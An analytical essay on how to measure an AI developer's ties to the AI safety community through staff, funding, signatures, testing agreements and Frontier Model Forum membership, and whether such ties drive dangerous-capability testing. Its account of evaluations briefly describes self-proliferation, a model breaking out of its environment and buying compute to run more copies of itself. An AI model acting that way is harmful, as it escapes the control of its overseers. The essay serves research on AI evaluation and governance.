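# How to measure the strength of an AI developer's ties to the AI safety community

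## Why anyone measures these ties

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, organizations and funders whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the end of humanity. Some companies that train general-purpose AI models hire from this network, take its money or sign its public statements, while others have almost nothing to do with it. Researchers want to measure these ties mainly to learn whether AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities because of the community's influence or would do so anyway.

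Ties to the AI safety community are hard to measure because a company can have one kind of tie and lack another, as xAI and Meta did at the end of 2024. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that calls for the risk of extinction from AI to get the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They were Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI safety* pointed out that the only adviser xAI listed at its launch was Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. But xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on the safety of advanced models. Meta had joined the forum in May 2024, but none of its leaders had signed the statement, an absence that the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted.

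Meta had weaker ties to the safety community than xAI when measured by signatures, but stronger ties when measured by membership.

### The community and the tests

The safety community has no membership list, and people disagree about who belongs to it. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, describes it as "a social cluster of people who care about these risks", meaning the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Non-profits make up much of its core. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy, while METR and Apollo Research examine companies' models from outside. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded Apollo in its early days and also gave money to OpenAI, one sign that the community can be hard to separate from the industry.

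Dangerous-capability testing means finding out whether a model could give serious help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or could act dangerously on its own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential account of it. The paper focuses on extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. A capability test might check whether a model can find a flaw in a computer system and write code to exploit it, while a different kind of test would check whether the model would ever do this unasked. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which covers a model that breaks out of its environment, earns money and pays for computers to run more AI systems.

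Shevlane and colleagues also described when developers should test. A developer would first test weaker models to forecast what the next one might be able to do. It would repeat the tests at intervals while training the new model and again before release, when it would give access to outside researchers and auditors as well as its own staff. Bad results would be a reason to delay or pause training, or to restrict the release.

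Several developers now test their models for dangerous capabilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each warned, based on their own evaluations, that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. The same document states that current tests are not good enough to rule out any given harmful capability. A published test is therefore evidence of effort more than of safety, and its quality is very hard to score from outside. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post comparing companies' practices, did not assess the quality of particular tests because its author had not worked out which ones were good. Comparisons of companies therefore have to use a cruder outcome, namely whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results.

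### Why people suspect a causal link

The ControlAI adviser calls evaluations the safety community's flagship project and criticizes them because, in the adviser's view, they help AI companies and draw effort away from regulation. The community and the companies also share people. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues had 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit. Another author, Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI at the time and later became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

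Similar ideas then appear in company policy. Google's safety framework of May 2024, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), has a level for models that can acquire resources on their own and use them to run extra copies of themselves. This is close to self-proliferation in the 2023 table. Nobody from Amazon co-wrote the paper, but Amazon's framework treats automated AI research as a danger, which is similar to AI development, another of the table's nine entries. The community's ideas may have reached Amazon through the rest of the industry, or any company that thinks for long enough about what its models could do may end up with much the same worries. The texts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

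Governments are another possible cause. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models over their cyber capabilities. Laws may matter too. One reply to the ControlAI adviser cites the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and adds that evaluators' work often helped to get such rules passed. If that is right, regulation is partly an indirect way for the community to influence developers and only partly a rival explanation. Companies' own accounts do not separate the causes either. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has a single sentence crediting academic researchers, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US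 government as sources of advice on risk.

*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a history without the safety community. In that world DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and cloud providers sell language models as dull infrastructure and leave guardrails to the customer. AI arrives later, then accelerates faster, and hardly anyone attends to safety until it is probably too late. The author says the story is not evidence, but it illustrates a real difficulty in that the community may have influenced which companies exist, as well as how they behave. Comparing existing companies cannot measure the influence on which ones exist, though it can address the narrower question of whether companies with stronger ties do more testing.

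The narrower question still matters in practice. Funders have to decide whether evaluation work deserves more money, and it deserves less if companies would have tested without it. Governments have to decide how far to rely on voluntary testing. Axios (2026) reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. If a company tests because of its ties to the community, the testing may stop when the people who had those ties leave. Testing that is based on law or self-interest should depend less on particular staff, though laws and interests also change.

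### The comparison

To gauge the safety community's influence, researchers can sort developers into strongly tied and weakly tied groups, then count how many in each group test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. The community's influence looks larger if the weakly tied companies test much less than the strongly tied ones, and smaller if they test as much.

Suppose five of six strongly tied developers publish tests, or 83 percent, but only one of four weakly tied developers does, or 25 percent. That gap of 58 points would suggest that the ties influence testing. If three of the four weakly tied developers published tests, the gap would be only 8 points, leaving little to explain. In groups this small, misclassifying one company can change the result, so classifying the companies needs as much care as counting which ones publish tests. Even a gap of zero would not rule out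 influence, because a weakly tied company may test only after strongly tied rivals have made testing normal.

Developers differ enough in their safety practices to make measuring these ties worthwhile. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic still earned only a C+, Axios reported. These grades cannot replace a measure of the outcome, because testing is only part of the six areas of safety practice they cover. The institute is also a safety organization itself and may reward habits its own community favours.

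Of the two companies from 2024, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index between the previous edition and the summer of 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta is the tied company if ties are measured by Forum membership, so its rise and xAI's fall are much what a theory of community influence would predict. If ties are measured by signatures, xAI is the tied company and the pattern is reversed. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but the example shows how far the conclusion can depend on the choice of measure.

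### Five indicators

An indicator is one observable fact that serves as evidence of a tie. There are five candidates:

- A developer may employ people who came from alignment organizations, which work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.
- It may have received money linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and is a main source of funding for AI safety work.
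- Its leaders may have signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk.
- It may have an agreement that lets a government safety institute test its models, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025) or the UK AI Security Institute.
- It may belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and which runs on fees from its member firms.

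The five indicators measure different things. Signing takes little effort and indicates something about one person's views. Forum membership costs money and commits a company, but mostly to other companies. Some ties don't appear in any of the five. For example, none records that Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for firm limits on AI. He is listed under *Individual Signatories*, next to the heads of several safety non-profits.

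### Ten developers and two dates

The comparison covers ten developers, all of which train their own general-purpose models:

- Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded by former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Google makes the Gemini models, largely through its research laboratory Google DeepMind, and the two count as one developer.
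- Microsoft, the software and cloud company, is a major backer of OpenAI and also trains models of its own.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made the Llama models and more recently Muse Spark.
- Amazon, the retailer and cloud company, trains the Nova models.
- xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026.
- Mistral, based in Paris, is the leading European developer.
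- DeepSeek is a Chinese company best known for capable models that anyone can download.
- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is a Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

Eight of the companies in the sample are also among the nine graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026). The ninth is Alibaba Cloud, which is not in the sample. The sample also includes Microsoft and Amazon, which the institute does not grade. Leaving them out would remove two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members from the sample. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) shows a board with one representative from each of the six companies that were members at the end of 2024.

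A researcher should fix the list of companies before looking at which ones test, because otherwise the choice of companies can produce the result. For instance, replacing DeepSeek with a Chinese developer that has a fuller record of published tests may make the weakly tied group look more careful, although no company has changed its behaviour. A fixed list cannot guarantee that the ten companies are typical of the industry, but it stops anyone from adjusting the sample until the answer looks right.

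Coding a developer means recording whether each indicator applies to it on a given date, here 31 December 2024 and early December 2026. "Weakly tied" therefore always means weakly tied on a particular measure at a particular date. On the first date, Meta and Amazon had been in the Forum for seven months and xAI was still a separate company. The second shows the current position. Using both dates makes it possible to see whether a company that gained or lost ties changed its testing afterwards.

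xAI is the developer for which the date matters most. SpaceX announced the acquisition on 2 February 2026, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. The company officially became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October Musk said that it would change its name again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported. By 22 October the new name was on the company's own website. For the comparison it remains one developer, the maker of Grok, under the name xAI at both dates. A tie that belongs only to SpaceX's rocket or satellite business does not count towards it.

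## Deciding what counts as a tie and who counts as the safety community

Anyone coding the ten developers first has to decide who belongs to the safety community and which links to it count. These decisions can change the result as much as the data can. For instance, if government testers belong to the community, a company gains a tie by signing a testing agreement with CAISI, even if it has never dealt with an alignment non-profit.

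### Where the community ends

People draw the boundary in roughly three places, and each choice lets in different indicators.

| Version | Who belongs | Indicators that can show a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Alignment non-profits and effective-altruist funders | Staff, money, the 2023 statement |
| Middle | The narrow group plus university researchers who work on AI safety | The same three, with more former employers on the list |
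| Broad | The middle group plus government safety institutes and the safety teams inside AI companies | All five |

Research on how the community formed supports something close to the narrow version. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups came together through an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters a great deal now. The paper dates the community's beginnings to the early 2000s.

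The team studied four places where the community does its work: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, meaning close observation of a group's practices. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They noticed that many members had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy, had read the same few books, and that a lot of them worked in technology companies. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt in 2022, but the community continued.

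A search that begins with one funder will mostly find people that funder likes, so its results will lean toward effective altruism. It can also pick up people with little commitment. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some of the fund's money bought computer science professors a semester free of teaching, and that the professors saw it as just another grant. Ahmed had also met people wearing effective-altruist merchandise who liked the community but did not agree with all of its ideas. A coder who treated every grant or friendship as membership would count both groups.

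Later writers have drawn the boundary more widely, or argued that others should. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use "Catastrophic Conception" for definitions that limit the field to catastrophic harms, and quote Ahmed's paper as an example. They contrast it with a conception that covers harm from AI in general. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that a focus on existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety from other directions. On this wider view, someone who makes a self-driving car's vision system harder to fool is doing safety work, even if they never think about extinction.

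How much the middle version adds depends on how separate university researchers are from the people in the narrow one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. If so, the middle version would add many university researchers with few links to the narrow group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) offers a way to check this by mapping who writes papers with whom. It found that more than four in five collaborations stayed inside either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as bias. A coder could use such a map to decide which academics to include.

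The same paper traces AI safety from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned their worries into five technical problems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote it while working at Google and later co-founded Anthropic. Company researchers have therefore been close to the centre of the field for a decade, which is an argument for the broad version.

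Some members of the safety community already use the broad definition informally. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams alongside METR, Apollo Research and the non-profit Redwood Research as larger organizations doing safety work. Tech Policy Press's *The AI Safety community exists but its impact is uncertain* likewise describes members from many countries and disciplines, with varying financial interests in the spread of AI.

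Belief in AI risk alone can't determine who belongs to the safety community. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. If that opinion made someone a member, half of AI researchers would belong, and all ten developers would probably employ dozens of members.

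The broad version creates two problems for the comparison. A developer with its own safety team would be tied to the community just by employing that team, so a coder has to leave out each developer's own staff. And if safety institutes belong to the community, any testing that governments bring about counts as the community's influence, so the comparison can't separate government influence from community influence.

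The narrow version is the better main choice for this question, with the broad one as a check. It requires the researcher to list the organizations that count before looking at any company. The list might include METR, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The narrow version will miss any influence the community has on a company through a government institute.

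### How strong a tie is

Sociologists' standard account of what makes a tie strong covers ties between people. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), Mark Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, its intimacy (how far they confide in each other) and the services they do for one another. Granovetter thought the combination was probably linear, meaning a weighted sum of the four, and left the weights to later research.

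Peter Marsden and Karen Campbell tested possible measures in *Measuring Tie Strength* (1984). They used three surveys, from the United States and West Germany, in which people described their closest friends. How close people felt to the friend was, on balance, the best measure. Frequency of contact overstated the strength of ties between neighbours and between co-workers, who meet whether or not they are close. Length of acquaintance overstated it for relatives.

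A company has no feelings, so the measure that worked best for people is the one that does not carry over to firms. The other parts of Granovetter's definition have rough equivalents:

- Time becomes the number of years a link has lasted, or the years a company's leader spent at an alignment organization.
- Confiding becomes access to things a company normally keeps private, such as a model before its release.
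- Services become money, computing power, advice or staff.

Marsden and Campbell's warning about neighbours and co-workers also applies here. Anthropic, OpenAI and several safety non-profits work in or near San Francisco and hire from the same pool, so they would exchange some staff even if they shared no concerns. A developer's size has a similar effect. Google employs so many people that a few are likely to have come from almost any organization, and a raw count would make it look closer to the community than a small company where a few of the community's members run the research. Measuring the share of staff, or counting only leaders, avoids some of this problem.

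Granovetter's main argument also limits what a low score can mean. Close friends tend to know the same things, so new information often arrives through acquaintances. Among the professionals Granovetter interviewed, 54 had recently found a new job through a contact. Only about 17 percent of them had been seeing that contact often, and about 28 percent had been seeing the contact once a year or less. Similarly, a developer could learn how to run a test for bioweapons knowledge from a single former colleague at METR. Weakly tied companies may feel little pressure to test, but they may still know about the tests.

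### Turning people's links into a fact about a company

Economists who study political connections also have to decide when a person's ties count as a firm's. In *Politically Connected Firms* (2006), Mara Faccio coded 20,202 listed companies in 47 countries. A company counted as connected if one of its top officers, or anyone controlling at least 10 percent of its votes, was a member of parliament or a minister, or was closely related to a top politician or party. Top officers were the chief executive, president, vice-president, chairman or secretary. Under this rule, 541 of the companies were connected.

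Most of Faccio's rule is mechanical. It specifies which people can connect a company and how large a shareholder's stake must be, so anyone with the same lists of names should get nearly the same answer. The exception is the category of close relationships, which includes friendships. Faccio had to rely partly on press reports and earlier studies to identify these relationships.

A version for AI developers might count a company as tied if its chief executive, a founder still working there, a board member or a holder of 10 percent of the votes has worked for, funded or helped govern an organization on the fixed list. This would exclude some links that look important, such as Dan Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI. A coder could add advisers, as long as the change applies to all ten developers and is made before the coding starts.

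Faccio found more connections in countries with more transparent systems. Some of that pattern may reflect better records, since a friendship that no journalist reports can't enter the data. English-language sources also contain little about the staff and funders of DeepSeek and Zhipu, so a coder who finds nothing may write "no tie" when the correct entry is "unknown". The coding sheet therefore needs a separate value for missing evidence.

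### From the concept to a score

Robert Adcock and David Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001), a paper on method in political science, separates four levels that coders often run together. Applied to one possible tie, they look like this:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a company being "close to AI safety", including shared beliefs, friendships, funding and a good reputation.
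2. The systematized concept is the one meaning the researcher adopts. Here it is a documented link between a developer and the safety community through people, money, endorsement, access or membership.
3. The indicator is an observable fact, such as whether any current board member has worked for an organization on the list.
4. The score is what the coder writes down for one case, for example "yes" for a given developer on 31 December 2024.

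The researcher works down from the concept to the indicators and scores, and then back up. If a score looks absurd to people who know the company, the fault may lie in the coding, the indicator or the concept, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a company gets a "yes" because a board member once spent a summer as an intern at a listed non-profit. The "yes" is correct under the rule, so the indicator needs a minimum length of employment.

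Adcock and Collier also describe three ways to check validity. One is to ask whether the indicators cover the whole concept and nothing else. The five candidates seem to cover it well, with one each for people (staff), money (funding), endorsement (the 2023 statement), access (testing agreements) and membership (the Forum), but they miss some ties, such as Jie Tang's signature on the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

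Another check is whether different indicators of the same concept agree, which they did not for xAI and Meta at the end of 2024. The remaining check is whether the measure behaves as a well-established theory predicts. This check is of little use here because the obvious theory, that ties lead companies to test, is itself in question.

How much the disagreement between xAI and Meta matters depends on how the indicators relate to the concept. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox set out the difference in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* (1991). Some indicators reflect an underlying condition, as a high temperature and a sore throat reflect an infection. Others make up the thing measured, as rent, food and heating make up the cost of living. In symbols, with C for a company's closeness to the community and x₁ to x₅ for the five indicators:

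- If the indicators reflect closeness, each one is xᵢ = aᵢC + eᵢ, where aᵢ is how strongly closeness shows up in that indicator and eᵢ is error.
- If they constitute closeness, then C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅, where each w is the weight of one indicator.

If a single underlying closeness causes all the indicators, they should rise and fall together, and the researcher can drop one and lose only some precision. Meta's Forum membership without signatures, and xAI's signatures without membership, would then suggest that at least one of the two indicators is a poor measure. If the indicators instead make up closeness, they need not agree. Meta would have one part of a tie and xAI another, and dropping an indicator would change what "tie" means.

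Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of its parts, while Marsden and Campbell treated their measures as signs of an underlying strength. Granovetter's approach seems more plausible for companies. A leader's signature might reflect a general sympathy with the community, but a grant or a group of former METR staff is itself a connection, whatever anyone feels about it. A researcher who takes this view can't use agreement among the indicators as proof of quality, and has to defend each choice of what to include and how to weight it.

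### Ties, approval and good conduct

In November 2026, a large part of the safety community publicly condemned Anthropic, a developer with some of the best-known ties to that community. A coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety had organized the statement. The signers say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

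The center added more specific charges. One was that in February Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

None of this removes Anthropic's ties, which include its staff's past jobs and its leaders' signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that four of its leaders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, signed the same center's 2023 statement. A tie is a channel through which one side can affect the other, by criticism as well as praise. Critics who used to work with a company's researchers may affect it more than admirers whom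 nobody there has met.

The list of signers also shows that signing a safety group's text does not make someone a member of the community. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the safety movement and now campaigns against its ideology. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who signed in 2023, signed this one too, but by then he was running another company, River AI, so his second signature probably does not tie xAI to the community.

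The community did not act as one either. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares, who posts as So8res, argued that Anthropic's behaviour does not make sense even on its leaders' own view of the danger. A few weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had given a more mixed verdict, crediting the company with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. None of the roughly ninety people named on the statement's website at its launch was listed under METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research, though some of their staff may have signed later. A coder recording "the community's opinion of Anthropic" would therefore have to decide whose opinions to count.

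Leaving out opinion makes the measure simpler, and there is a stronger reason to leave out conduct. If responsible behaviour raised a company's score for ties, and responsible behaviour included testing, then strongly tied companies would test more by definition.

Even a correctly recorded tie doesn't show whether the community is influencing the company or the reverse. Researchers from an alignment non-profit might join a developer and insist on testing before release. But a developer that hires a non-profit's best researchers gains their skills and may lose some likely critics. Outside testers who need access to its models have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and so do non-profits whose donors hold its shares. If the company has this kind of influence, strong ties could go with weaker testing, because the people best placed to object would have the most to lose.

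Each reading has some support. The signers of the November statement plainly believe the second, at least in part, since they accuse Anthropic of using its safety reputation to win over staff. But the heads of several safety non-profits signed the statement, which is evidence against complete capture. Alexander responds to a related suspicion, that companies talk about extinction for commercial gain, by pointing out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This makes it likely that the ideas came first, but it is weaker evidence about what happened once the companies became rich. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public.

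Another possibility, which Torres raised with Hendrix, is that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all grew out of the same movement that produced AI safety as a field. If so, the founders' beliefs could explain both the ties and the testing, with neither causing the other. Torres groups effective altruism with several other ideologies, and critics may find the grouping too loose, but a shared origin would pose the same problem whatever the movement is called.

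Coding each tie as a yes or a no can't settle these questions, but recording its date and direction would help. Moves from Redwood Research to Anthropic should be recorded separately from moves the other way, and grants to a company separately from donations by its shareholders. Influence on the company is more plausible if the developer began testing soon after people from the community arrived than if it was already testing before the ties formed.

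## Counting staff who came from alignment organizations

People take knowledge and contacts with them when they change jobs, so hiring is probably the most direct way for the safety community to affect what a developer does. Someone who has tested at METR how well models can act on their own, and who then joins Amazon, can run similar tests there and ask former colleagues for advice. To measure this tie, a researcher lists the organizations that qualify, sets a minimum time that someone must have worked at one, counts the people at each developer who meet it, and divides by the number of staff in the company or in some part of it.

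### The list and the minimum stay

The alignment non-profits that a narrow list would include, such as METR and Apollo Research, are all small. According to an estimate from September 2025, METR had 31 full-time technical staff, Apollo 19, Redwood 10 and the Center for AI Safety 5. Even with years of turnover, such organizations could have supplied only a small fraction of the staff of ten AI developers.

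MATS, a fellowship that trains people for AI safety research, is much larger than the other organizations. In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS said it had supported more than 500 researchers. Including it on the list could add more people to the count than all the other organizations combined.

MATS is also less separate from the companies, because its mentors come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Redwood. If a fellow works under an Anthropic researcher and then takes a job at Anthropic, the company may just have used MATS to find a recruit. That is still a tie, but weaker evidence that the community influenced the company. A coder should therefore give two counts for each developer, one with MATS and one without.

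The minimum stay can also decide whether MATS fellows count. MATS told applicants to its ninth cohort that the programme lasts 12 weeks, or 84 days, so a three-month minimum would exclude almost every fellow who did not stay on for an extension. A ten-week minimum would include them all. It seems fairer to require employees to have stayed six months, which excludes summer interns, and fellows to have completed the programme.

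The coder should count people rather than entries on alumni lists, because many people do more than one fellowship. Among 647 alumni of nine late-stage fellowships, including MATS and the one run by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 139 had done at least one other. Adding up the programmes' own totals would count those people more than once.

### Where alumni go

Published career data show more clearly that people stay in AI safety than which company they join. MATS reports that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them work at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo. MATS does not break this total down by employer, so Anthropic could have 20 of these alumni or 100.

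In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey. The analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that replying was voluntary and that successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its summary also puts the share working at AI safety organizations at 50 to 80 percent or more, depending on the cohort, while its table puts it at 83 to 100 percent. For these reasons, a coder can't take employment shares from it. The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. Twenty-four people named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor, which suggests that the programme creates the kind of personal links that count as ties.

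Some people who train in AI safety go on to other work. An early survey of MATS alumni found 1.4 percent working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. In later career data from the programme, safety jobs outnumbered capabilities jobs by about 8 to 1. Across the nine fellowships, an estimated 30 of the 647 alumni, or about 4.5 percent, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. This estimate is rough and could be quite wrong, because the person who made it used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who worked in safety.

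A coder should count alumni of alignment organizations even if they now work on capabilities, since they have the same contacts as other alumni. The coder should also record each person's role, because twenty former fellows on a safety team could affect testing more than twenty who speed up training.

The size of the whole field sets a rough upper limit on these flows. The September 2025 estimate was about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy, up from about 400 in 2022. Its author found 115 organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. People at the listed organizations soon offered corrections. One at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 technical staff where the estimate had 10. Another, at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people, thought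 perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. If such errors cancel out, the total may be about right, but the figure for any single organization could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Estimating the people that profiles miss

Coders usually find former staff through professional networking profiles, old staff pages and the affiliations printed on research papers. Each source is incomplete. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates how many people appear in none of these sources.

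Suppose a coder searches for former alignment staff at one developer. Networking profiles yield 40 names and research papers yield 30, with 12 names on both lists. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different people. Of the 30 people found through papers, 12 also have a profile, which is 40 percent. If profiles cover 40 percent of everyone, and the coder found 40 profiles, there must be about 100 people in all:

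N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The estimate implies that 42 people appear on neither list. A common correction for small samples lowers the estimate to about 97, with a wide 95 percent interval of roughly 65 to 129.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true of careers. A researcher who publishes a lot and wants to be known will probably also have an up-to-date profile, while someone who works on confidential security tests may have neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 20 shared names instead of 12, lists of the same length would give (40 × 30) / 20 = 60, only ten more than the coder would already have found.

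People who never appear in public cause a worse error. If the developer employs 140 former alignment staff and 40 of them have no profile and publish nothing, the two lists cover only the other 100. The formula can then give exactly 100, with no sign that anyone is missing. A coder should therefore treat the result as a likely minimum when the sources tend to find the same people.

Failing to match names has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If four of the twelve people on both lists spell their names differently on their papers, the coder finds an overlap of only eight and gets an estimate of 150. Checking each near-match by hand fixes most of these errors. A third list, such as speakers at safety conferences, helps show whether the first two depend on each other.

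The method works best where it is least needed, at developers such as Google and Anthropic. They publish many papers with named authors, so their lists will be long enough to compare. A search for former METR staff at DeepSeek might find one name for the first list and none for the second. The overlap is then zero, so the formula divides by zero and the entry should be "unknown".

### Choosing what to divide by

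A raw count favours large companies, so the coder has to turn it into a share. The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two companies, as this invented example shows:

| Measure | Small company | Large company | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former alignment staff | 20 | 60 | Large |
| Share of all staff | 20 of 400 (5%) | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | Small |
| Share of research staff | 18 of 225 (8%) | 54 of 450 (12%) | Large |
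| Share of safety staff | 16 of 40 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | Small |
| Share of senior leaders | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | Large |

The large company has many salespeople and support staff, so people from alignment organizations make up a tiny share of its total staff, even though its researchers are more likely than the small company's to come from those organizations. Nearly all of the small company's alignment people work on one team, and none is in top leadership.

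Dividing by all staff is convenient because total headcounts are the easiest to find. But AI companies are hiring many people for jobs outside research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Job adverts are not the same as hires, but the direction is clear. If 30 of a company's 1,000 employees came from alignment organizations, their share is 3 percent. If the company then hires 1,000 salespeople, the share falls to 1.5 percent, even though none of the 30 has left.

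Google is also hard to measure because most of its employees don't work on AI. Epoch AI counts only Google DeepMind's staff in its own headcounts, but cautions that the comparison with OpenAI is inexact because many OpenAI employees do support work that people elsewhere in Google do for DeepMind. Leaving out Google's support staff would make Google look more closely tied to the safety community than OpenAI even if the two had identical research teams.

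Safety staff are the people most likely to run dangerous-capability tests, but they are hard to use as the denominator because nobody agrees on who counts as safety staff. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She found about 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent, according to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

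Six months earlier, the estimate of the field's size had put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI at 15. The larger count probably included jobs such as trust and safety, which deals with abuse by users, since OpenAI surely did not hire 185 more researchers in half a year. If ten people at OpenAI had come from listed organizations, they would make up 67 percent of the safety staff on the narrower count and 5 percent on the wider one.

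The share also gives absurd results for very small teams. If xAI has two safety staff and one came from Apollo, its share is 50 percent, and OpenAI would need 100 such people to match that. A company could also raise its share by firing safety staff who came from elsewhere.

Companies also reorganize their teams, which can move people in or out of "safety staff" while they go on doing the same work. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, lost the leader of its AGI Readiness team that October and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, as The Next Web reported. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety, according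 to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

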